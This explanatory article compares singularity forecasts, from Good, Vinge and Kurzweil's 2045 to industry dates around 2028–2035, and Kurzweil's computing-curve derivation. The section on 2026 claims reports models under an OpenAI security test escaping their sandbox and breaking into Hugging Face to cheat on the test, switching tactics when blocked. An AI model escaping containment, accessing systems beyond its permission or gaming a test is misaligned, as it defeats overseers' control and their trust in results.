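# Forecasts of an AI-driven singularity around 2035, and how they compare with Kurzweil's 2045

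## What a singularity is and what a date for it refers to

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too deep for people to predict or control. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the idea popular, dates it to 2045. Some researchers, forecasters and company heads expect it in the early or middle 2030s, or think the superhuman AI that would lead to it will exist by then. In 2026 some technology executives declared that it had begun. These dates are hard to compare because writers use the word for different events, and a single forecaster may date those events fifteen years apart.

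### Four meanings of the word

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). In one sentence of this long memoir, Ulam recalls a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence contains no date or mention of thinking machines, and Ulam doesn't make clear which of the two men phrased it that way.

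In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good did not use the word "singularity" for this, but forecasters who adopt his mechanism can date the arrival of the first ultraintelligent machine.

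The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge emphasized what people could no longer foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be intelligence greater than human, and Vinge allowed four routes to it: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity. Von Neumann's remark therefore did not quite qualify, because von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge also quoted Good's condition that his machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that it would be, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than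 people are the tools of rabbits.

Kurzweil expects a later singularity than Vinge does, and a more comfortable one for people. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a period in which technology changes so quickly that it permanently transforms human life. The central change is a merger of human thinking with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says more specifically that nanotechnology will connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He chose the word singularity because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend such a shift. But he expects them to enhance their minds fast enough to adapt, so he sees the limit on understanding that defines the event for Vinge as temporary.

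None of these descriptions comes with a test that would settle whether the event had happened. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, tried to remove the vagueness by splitting the term in two:

- In a weak singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.
- In a strong singularity, machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.

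People can argue endlessly about how to measure intelligence, and so about when the weak singularity occurs. In the strong singularity, a quantity goes to infinity, so it passes any threshold people might pick. In Kendiukhov's illustration, the weak singularity arrives after about ten years and the strong one roughly two years later.

This precise definition cannot be met literally, since no machine can be infinitely intelligent. Kendiukhov admits this and treats the infinity as an approximation that marks a change of regime. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise reserves "singularity" for infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict singularity, but today's computers are so far below the physical limits that growth up to those limits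 would be a fair approximation of one. A date from a strong-singularity formula is therefore the date by which the formula must have stopped working. Something dramatic may happen before then, but the formula alone is not enough to predict what it would be.

### From human-level AI to merger

Many of the forecasts for the 2030s assume a sequence of steps. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. AI then develops its more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this makes progress accelerate sharply, the result is called an intelligence explosion. The explosion leads to superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which then transforms the economy. The last step, merger with machines, features mainly in Kurzweil's account.

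These events may not happen in the order listed. Kendiukhov points out that AI could become better than people at developing AI while it was still less intelligent than they are in general, in which case the acceleration would start before AGI. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to create superhuman minds than building them from scratch. If so, something like Kurzweil's merger would come first instead of last.

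The time between the steps is also uncertain, including the time between superintelligence and a transformed economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving AI software, improving chip technology, and producing more chips. Software work will probably be automated first and chip production last. Software also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. If software improvements alone were enough to drive an intelligence explosion, superintelligence could exist for a while before factories changed much.

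Take an imaginary forecaster, Marta, with one settled set of beliefs about all this.

| Step | Marta's date | Who might call this the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2030 | Kendiukhov (weak form), near enough |
| AI does nearly all AI research | 2032 | Someone who dates the start of the feedback loop |
| Superintelligence | 2034 | Vinge; also the arrival of Good's ultraintelligent machine |
| The economy doubles within a year | 2038 | Von Neumann, arguably |
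| Merger of human and machine minds | 2045 | Kurzweil |

A forecaster can date the singularity to 2030, 2034 or 2045 without changing her mind about what will happen, depending on how she defines the word. If a journalist presents her 2034 as a disagreement with Kurzweil's 2045, the two forecasters may only be using different definitions.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, communicating by text indistinguishably from a person. He says a machine that can do this will already far surpass the best humans in most fields. He expects self-improving AI and links between the brain and the cloud in the 2030s, and a many-millionfold extension of the mind by 2045. Under Vinge's definition, that schedule puts the singularity between 2029 and the late 2030s. At least part of the gap between Kurzweil's 2045 and forecasts of 2035 therefore comes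 from different definitions.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Many of the dates come from growth curves, and two kinds of curve behave very differently. One is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. In Kurzweil's illustration, lily pads on a lake double every few days. When the owner goes on holiday, they cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings later they cover all of it, because seven doublings multiply their area by 128. The growth surprises the owner, but exponential growth is finite at every date.

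In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Hutter quotes an argument for such growth from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three.

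| Doublings so far | Size | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic | Length of latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 months |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 | 3 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 | about 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 | about 2 minutes |

The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4. After *t* years the size is 4/(4 − *t*). At *t* = 4 the formula divides by zero, which is what mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody should take it literally, because the bottom rows have a new generation of computers arriving in two minutes, and no factory produces one that fast.

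The argument assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work. If each doubling needed twice as much work as the one before, researchers who thought twice as fast would still take two years for each doubling, and growth would be only exponential.

Kurzweil writes in both books that the growth he forecasts is not hyperbolic, although he uses the curve *y* = 1/*x* to explain where the word singularity comes from. He expects growth rates to be extreme but finite. For computing, he describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This is faster than ordinary exponential growth, but Kendiukhov gives a curve of this shape as an example of one that does not reach infinity at any finite date.

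An exponential curve has no special date, so the forecaster has to bring in a threshold from outside, such as the computing power of a human brain. If two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings, and each doubling takes two years, their dates differ by about twenty years. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, the step from a thousand to a million takes about a day and a half. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less under hyperbolic growth, because the curve reaches nearly all the thresholds shortly before it goes to infinity.

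### Yudkowsky's argument that the definitions conflict

Yudkowsky thought people were combining these ideas without noticing that they conflict. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he divided views of the singularity into schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
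| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after such minds exist |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to the superhuman level |

He argued that the core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a person who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong form of Event Horizon is right, the prediction is impossible, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. If the strong form of Intelligence Explosion is right, the forecast rate of progress is too slow, because progress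 will no longer run at the speed of human engineers.

Yudkowsky's point about extrapolation holds even though he favors one of the schools he compares, and it applies particularly to 2045. Kurzweil expects AI to surpass most human abilities around 2029, then extends his trends another sixteen years. He therefore needs a reason to think the trends will continue once such AI exists, and his is that acceleration is a very old property of evolution and technology, which each new stage continues. A reader who doesn't accept this has little reason to trust the 2045 date, even if the 2029 one turns out to be right.

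Vinge, however, drew on all the schools without contradiction, because he used the smooth curve only up to the point where he expected it to break. He relied largely on the trend in computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, expected a runaway once it did, and declined to say much with confidence about what came after. Forecasts of superintelligence in the 2030s can avoid the conflict in the same way if they don't extend the curve past that point.

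### How to read a forecast

Suppose Marta's 2034 date for superintelligence is a median forecast. She then gives a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034 and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. She might also give a 15% chance that it arrives by 2029 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2055. The median need not be the single year she considers most likely, which usually comes earlier when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

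The median of a group's forecasts is the middle one when they are listed in order, and it doesn't show how much they differ. Five people who answer 2028, 2030, 2034, 2060 and 2100 have the same median, 2034, as five who answer 2033, 2034, 2034, 2035 and 2036.

"As early as 2030" is a much weaker statement, because it gives only the earliest date the speaker thinks possible. Someone whose median forecast is 2050 can still say it. News reports often leave out "as early as."

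Older forecasts show how much the wording matters. Good wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which amounts to a median no later than 2000. The forecast failed, but one miss proves little about a forecaster, because even a perfectly judged median has an even chance of being too early. Vinge gave a range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so the promised date kept moving later. Kurzweil stated that long-term trends suggest a singularity around 2045. He gave no probability for that date, so it is hard to say how late the event could be before he would count as wrong.

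A conditional forecast applies only if some condition is met. Hutter, for example, reasons about what follows if no disaster, active prevention or "disinclination" (people choosing not to go ahead) intervenes. Such conditions can move a date by years. Suppose Marta's median of 2034 assumes that superintelligence arrives at some point, and she gives that assumption a probability of 80%. Her unconditional probability of superintelligence by 2034 is then half of 80%, or 40%. Her unconditional median is the year by which her conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That year might be 2040.

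## Researchers and company heads who name dates around 2035

The year 2035 falls in the middle of a loose cluster of forecasts that runs from the late 2020s into the 2040s, and no one forecaster is known for it as Kurzweil is for 2045. Most of these forecasters are predicting when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive, which they may or may not call a singularity, and most rely on personal judgement.

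### Ten years from the mid-2020s

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, named 2035 most plainly. In June 2024 he told the company's annual meeting that AI might be one to ten times smarter than people by 2030, which he called AGI, and 10,000 times smarter by 2035, which he called superintelligence (AI News, 2024). Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported his earlier forecast that computers would exceed human intelligence within three decades, so by 2047, and would by then have a thousand times the IQ of the average person. In seven years Son moved his date forward by twelve years and raised the level he expected tenfold. The multiples mean little, because there is no test on which a machine could score 10,000 times better than a person.

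Other people gave a number of years instead of a calendar year, and the number was often ten. Son did so himself in October 2023, when he said AGI would arrive in less than ten years, according to Fortune (2023). Lockwood, who keeps public notes on such predictions, lists several more. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AI that matches people at any task in five to ten years, starting to emerge between 2030 and 2035. The head of the Chinese company Baidu thought AGI was more than ten years away. And in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would need another decade before they really worked, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines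 in 2026?*

A forecast of "ten years" made in 2023, 2024 or 2025 means 2033, 2034 or 2035, so the dates cluster partly because ten is a round number and these people were speaking in those years. Charles Platt's complaint to Vinge applies here, since a forecaster can renew a ten-year promise every year. But Son's record doesn't fit the complaint, because his dates moved closer over time.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, his estimate runs from March 2030 to September 2035.

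| Person | Date of statement | Event dated | Year named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Steady growth in computer hardware |
| Masayoshi Son | February 2017 | Computers exceed human intelligence | By 2047 | Growth in computing power |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Superintelligence becomes achievable | Possibly by 2033 | The company's judgement |
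| Masayoshi Son | October 2023 | AGI | By 2033 | Personal judgement |
| Masayoshi Son | June 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people | 2035 | Personal judgement |
| Sam Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030–2035 | Belief that current hardware is enough |
| Demis Hassabis | About 2025 | AGI starts to emerge | 2030–2035 | Personal judgement |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents that work properly | About 2035 | Poor quality of the agents he had seen |
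| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI trains its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 | Public test results, and a view of how AI research works |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly late 2027 or early 2028 | AI already superhuman in some fields |

Vinge's forecast is the oldest in the table and one of the few with reasoning a reader can follow. He reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power. That gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range. Vinge said he would be wrong if, as a minority at the workshop suspected, single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. The machines of 1992 might then fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early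 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress, and the singularity might never come. Hardware did not level off in that way, and his range does not end until 2030.

By the end of 2026, people working in AI were naming dates well before 2035. According to Lockwood's notes, Altman said in August that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. In October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. In November *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts saying that it might arrive as soon as 2027. Neither of these last two statements is a median forecast. Turner also called AI's abilities "spiky", meaning extraordinary in mathematics but still weak in some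 matters of common sense.

Opinions have also changed quickly. Two months after saying agents needed another decade, Karpathy tried some newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He didn't give a new date for AGI, but his reaction shows that his earlier estimate had little basis. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, moved his forecast slightly later. In January 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In 2026 he expected AI that could do most or all jobs to arrive in "much less than 5 years" and to take another one to five years to spread through office work.

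Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also forecast superhuman AI, but they derive their dates from a model of AI research. Of the other forecasters here, only Clark explains how he reached his forecast.

### Jack Clark's argument for 2028

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his AI research newsletter in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to train its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. This would be complete recursive self-improvement, which could come well before superintelligence. Clark doesn't date anything after it and writes only that people would be entering "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", which is close to what Vinge meant by a singularity.

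His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems consist of software, and AI can now write nearly any kind of software. On a standard test of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 94%.
2. AI can also work alone for longer, on tasks that would take a skilled person about twelve hours. Much of an AI researcher's day consists of shorter jobs, such as cleaning data and launching experiments.
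3. AI is getting better at the skills specific to AI research. It can reproduce published results and speed up training code. It can also adapt small models to new tasks, although there it achieves only about half the improvement that human researchers do.
4. One AI system can supervise others, so a team of them can take on a large project.
5. Most progress in AI comes from methodical work. Researchers enlarge a system that performs well, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. They rarely need an idea as original as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI with little originality could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly.
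6. Well-funded companies have made automating AI research their stated goal, so they will probably make some progress towards it.

The first four steps are mainly about engineering, and Clark concludes from them that AI can already automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, so the rest of his argument depends on the fifth step. He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. If it is like Lego, AI that can do the engineering can do nearly everything. If it sometimes needs an insight like Einstein's, AI that can do the engineering would be a very good assistant to human researchers but would not replace them.

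Clark admits that the evidence on AI's originality is mixed. He describes a project in which mathematicians directed a version of Google's Gemini model at about 700 of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. He also mentions the famous 37th move that the program AlphaGo played against a human Go champion in 2016. Ten years later, he could not point to a more impressive example of machine insight, which he counts as weak evidence against his own view. He gives 2027 only a 30% chance because he doubts AI's creativity.

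The AI researcher Herbie Bradley raises the same point. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he expects AI to take over the work of junior research scientists but sees less sign that it will acquire research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. He also doubts that it will put together a coherent research programme lasting years. The objection is serious because Clark's event is so demanding. If AI did 99% of the work at a leading company but a handful of people still decided which directions to pursue, Clark's event would not have happened, even though progress might have become much faster. Clark could therefore be wrong about the date but right about most of what he describes.

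If he gives 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, his median falls in the second half of 2028. The remaining 40% doesn't belong mainly to 2029 and 2030, because Clark writes that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, current technology has a fundamental deficiency and people will need to invent something new. Nobody knows how to predict when such an invention will come, and it could be 2031 or 2060. His argument therefore gives little direct support to 2035, since the feedback loop either starts several years earlier or has to wait for that invention.

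### Whether the singularity began in 2026

Two months after Clark's essay, an accident at OpenAI prompted some of the best-known people in the industry to say that the singularity had already arrived. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models undergoing a security test had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Elon Musk responded to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying on a podcast a few days later, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Clark made the same claim in October, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying, "The singularity is here."

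Altman describes a gradual singularity. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he declared that humanity was past the "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that people hotly debated this claim on social media. But Altman also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted by TechRadar). He imagined several feedback loops running together. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, summarizes them: AI improves research, which produces better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Altman expects people to have seen remarkable changes by 2030 and 2035, but he gives neither year as the date of the singularity.

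Altman cautiously described AI's contribution to its own development as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, different from an AI that updates its own code autonomously. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, contrasts this caution with the podcast remark. If a singularity is a long, gradual process with no defined threshold, Altman can say that it is under way in 2025, in 2026 and in 2035, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would contradict him.

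Hassabis uses a similar image but describes an earlier stage. In May 2026 he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and called current AI agents a dress rehearsal. That is compatible with his forecast of AGI between 2030 and 2035. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but that is a different event from the singularity.

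Musk's reason was that "AI is already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which dates his claims back to January. Vinge's definition is similar but refers to a mind greater than the human one. A machine can be superhuman at some tasks without being such a mind, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic. To meet Vinge's definition, AI would have to be superhuman at most of what people use intelligence for, and by Turner's account, months later, it still was not.

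In October, Clark said that the past year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun, citing AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. He expected a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology allows more capable AI. In the newsletter after the lecture, he named AI massively accelerating scientific advances as one of the hallmarks of the singularity. He added in *Import AI 482* that people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding this year's machine-written mathematics papers than the machines spent producing them.

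Clark's statement is compatible with his May forecast because the two concern different events. The singularity he described in his lecture still involves people, since he told his audience that every scientist would gain the ability to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. The event he expects by 2028 would happen without human involvement. However, listeners could easily take him to mean something more alarming. The Reuters account republished in Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) explains his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control.

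The answer is clearest for Good's version of the idea, because people inside a company can check whether machines are designing better machines without human help. In August 2026 machines were not doing this. Axios noted that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. In an account that Shivam quotes, Anthropic reported large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

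Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. He pointed out that Altman had said a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast if self-improving AI had already taken over the work. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. But he compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice the moment of crossing. The comparison fits unpredictability, which people may recognise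 only afterwards, better than it fits self-improvement, because an AI company would presumably notice if its researchers were no longer needed.

The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence of a singularity than the excitement about it suggests. James Barrat, who writes about the risks of AI, took it as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group replied that the models were doing a task people had set them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. He thinks a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed bad engineering. He says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the test wasn't properly sandboxed, that other institutions routinely contain risky software, and that the attack was "script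 kiddie automation", the kind of thing an unskilled hacker does with ready-made tools.

Crowcroft is probably right about the sandbox, but his description of the attack is harder to accept. According to Shivam, Hugging Face's investigators found that the software took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever a route was blocked. The incident shows capable software persistently pursuing a goal in a badly secured environment, which is worrying whether or not a singularity has begun.

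Crowcroft also argued that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have had software that improves software for decades. But he accepted that AI may become the main source of improvements in AI, calling this "certainly a thing slowly arriving". He and Clark agree on the direction of change but disagree on its speed and what to call it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected more generally that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is no evidence that we are. This is correct for exponential growth, but on a hyperbolic curve, someone who could see the doubling times shrinking would have evidence that the steep part was close.

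Anthropic's release dates are weak evidence of hyperbolic progress. Shivam cites successive gaps of 444, 186 and 73 days between the company's leading models. Each gap is about two-fifths of the one before, which is the hyperbolic pattern. But the average gap across 2026 was about 60 days, so the shrinking had already slowed. Release dates are also a poor measure of capability, because a company can give a smaller improvement a new version number.

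Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the idea that AI had passed this point "laughable". He considers a singularity a step beyond AGI. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that AGI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Such a list is useful because people on both sides can check it later, unlike metaphors such as foothills and event horizons.

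### Commercial interests and inside knowledge

Several of these forecasters would gain from being believed. Son told shareholders in 2024, "I think I was born to realize ASI," or artificial superintelligence, Fortune (2024) reported. He later announced a ten-year plan to make SoftBank the leading provider of platforms for it, according to Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead ‘Artificial Super Intelligence’ Revolution With Aggressive Bets*. He also gives his forecast as the reason to invest in SoftBank. When Clark spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, after its quarterly revenue had risen 45% to $16.8 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). Buyers may pay more for those shares if they think the singularity has begun and Anthropic is helping to bring it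 about.

Crowcroft says company heads talk this way "just to keep the hype afloat". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) argues that many of Altman's statements resemble sales pitches more than attempts to think about the future. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes superintelligence very seriously, thanks Altman for sharing his views but criticises Altman's essay for trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine.

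HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports that Donald Trump's White House has made a different accusation against Anthropic, that it spreads fear to obtain regulation that would strengthen its own position. In the same month as his 2028 forecast, Clark told students at Oxford that it would be better if humanity could slow the technology down. In Bangkok he asked companies to develop and share ways to slow it, and said that they should not be making these decisions alone. People can find a selfish motive for any statement, whether optimistic or a warning, so motives alone can't show whether it is true.

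The need to raise money can't explain why the dates differ. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and the head of Baidu have all been running AI laboratories that need a great deal of it, yet their dates for roughly human-level AI have ranged from 2026 to some time after 2034. This shared interest could still have made all the dates earlier, and so could selection, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to found or join a company that is trying to build it. Agreement among ten insiders is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people picked without regard to their views.

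There is some evidence that the concern goes beyond marketing, since people in the industry have asked for limits on AI, which would be an odd way to promote it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research moved too fast for the institutions meant to follow it. Clark and 21 others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later signed a paper that called for laws to prevent an intelligence explosion. Neither document gives a date for such an explosion.

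People inside AI companies know things that outsiders don't. In August 2026, while the public was using GPT-5.6, OpenAI was briefing officials about a more powerful model that it said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Such knowledge helps insiders forecast the next year, but it helps much less with 2035, which depends on systems that nobody has seen. Clark based his forecast mainly on public information, so readers can examine his reasoning without trusting him or Anthropic.

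Altman claimed that OpenAI would have its own AGI by the end of 2026. Inside knowledge should count most for a claim like this, but outsiders will find it hard to check because the system would be internal and Altman would decide whether to call it AGI.

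## How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gives 2029 as the year AI will pass a demanding Turing test, a date he has kept since 1999, and 2045 as the year of the singularity. Unlike most people who name a date for the singularity, he published the calculation behind his, so readers can redo it. Both dates depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper. The 2045 date also depends on how much computing he thinks it would take to transform human life, an amount he chose himself.

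### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains why Kurzweil expects computing to keep getting cheaper. The law is his claim that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage provides better tools for producing the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so each generation makes the next easier to design. Cheaper computing also attracts more spending, which speeds up progress further, so he expects double exponential growth.

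Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second (cps) $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on the graph's logarithmic scale, but his points curve upwards because the doubling time shortened. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote.

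Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But he counts five technologies in computing so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one approached its limit, engineers moved to another. He expected the shrinking of flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

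He also offers a small mathematical model. Computer power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge accumulates faster still, and the result is double exponential. (The final formula he prints has the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly than that, but solving his equations does give a double exponential.) The curve he fitted to the historical data is:

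cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time falls from just over 14 months in 2000 to about 8 months in 2045. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, growth will be slower than the curve predicts.

Kurzweil also makes the broader claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. People often quote this claim, but he does not use it to calculate 2045.

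### The computing power of a brain

To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needs a level for it to reach. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that level by starting with parts of the brain whose function researchers have reproduced in software and scaling up to the whole brain.

| Part of the brain | Computing needed to do its job | How he scales it up | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (Moravec's estimate) | 10 million detections of edges and motion a second, at 100 instructions each, or 10⁹ | The brain is 75,000 times heavier | About 10¹⁴ cps |
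| Hearing (Lloyd Watts) | 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as a person does | These regions hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | About 10¹⁴ cps |
| Cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10⁸ cps for 10⁴ neurons | The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons | About 10¹⁵ cps |

He then raises the figure to 10¹⁶ cps to be cautious. This is the computing power needed to do what the brain does without copying how each neuron works. Copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹ cps.

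The three estimates agree fairly well, but all of them are based on parts of the brain that process sights and sounds or control movement, and depend on the assumption that the parts used for reasoning need about as much computing for their size. Kurzweil replies that even large errors would matter little. The singularity would come about eight years later if his figure were a thousand times too low, fifteen years later if it were a million times too low, and twenty-one years later if it were a billion times too low.

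### The route to 2029

In 2005, $1,000 bought a little over 10⁹ calculations per second (cps), and Kurzweil projected that it would buy 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate for one human brain, by 2025. He moved that date up to about 2020 because special-purpose chips can do repetitive calculations a thousand times more cheaply and at least 99% of the computing power connected to the Internet was idle.

He expected the software to take about a decade longer, because people would develop it by working out how the brain works. In *A singularity q + a*, an interview about the book, Kurzweil (2005) said that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling roughly every year and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, which left a few years to build a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029.

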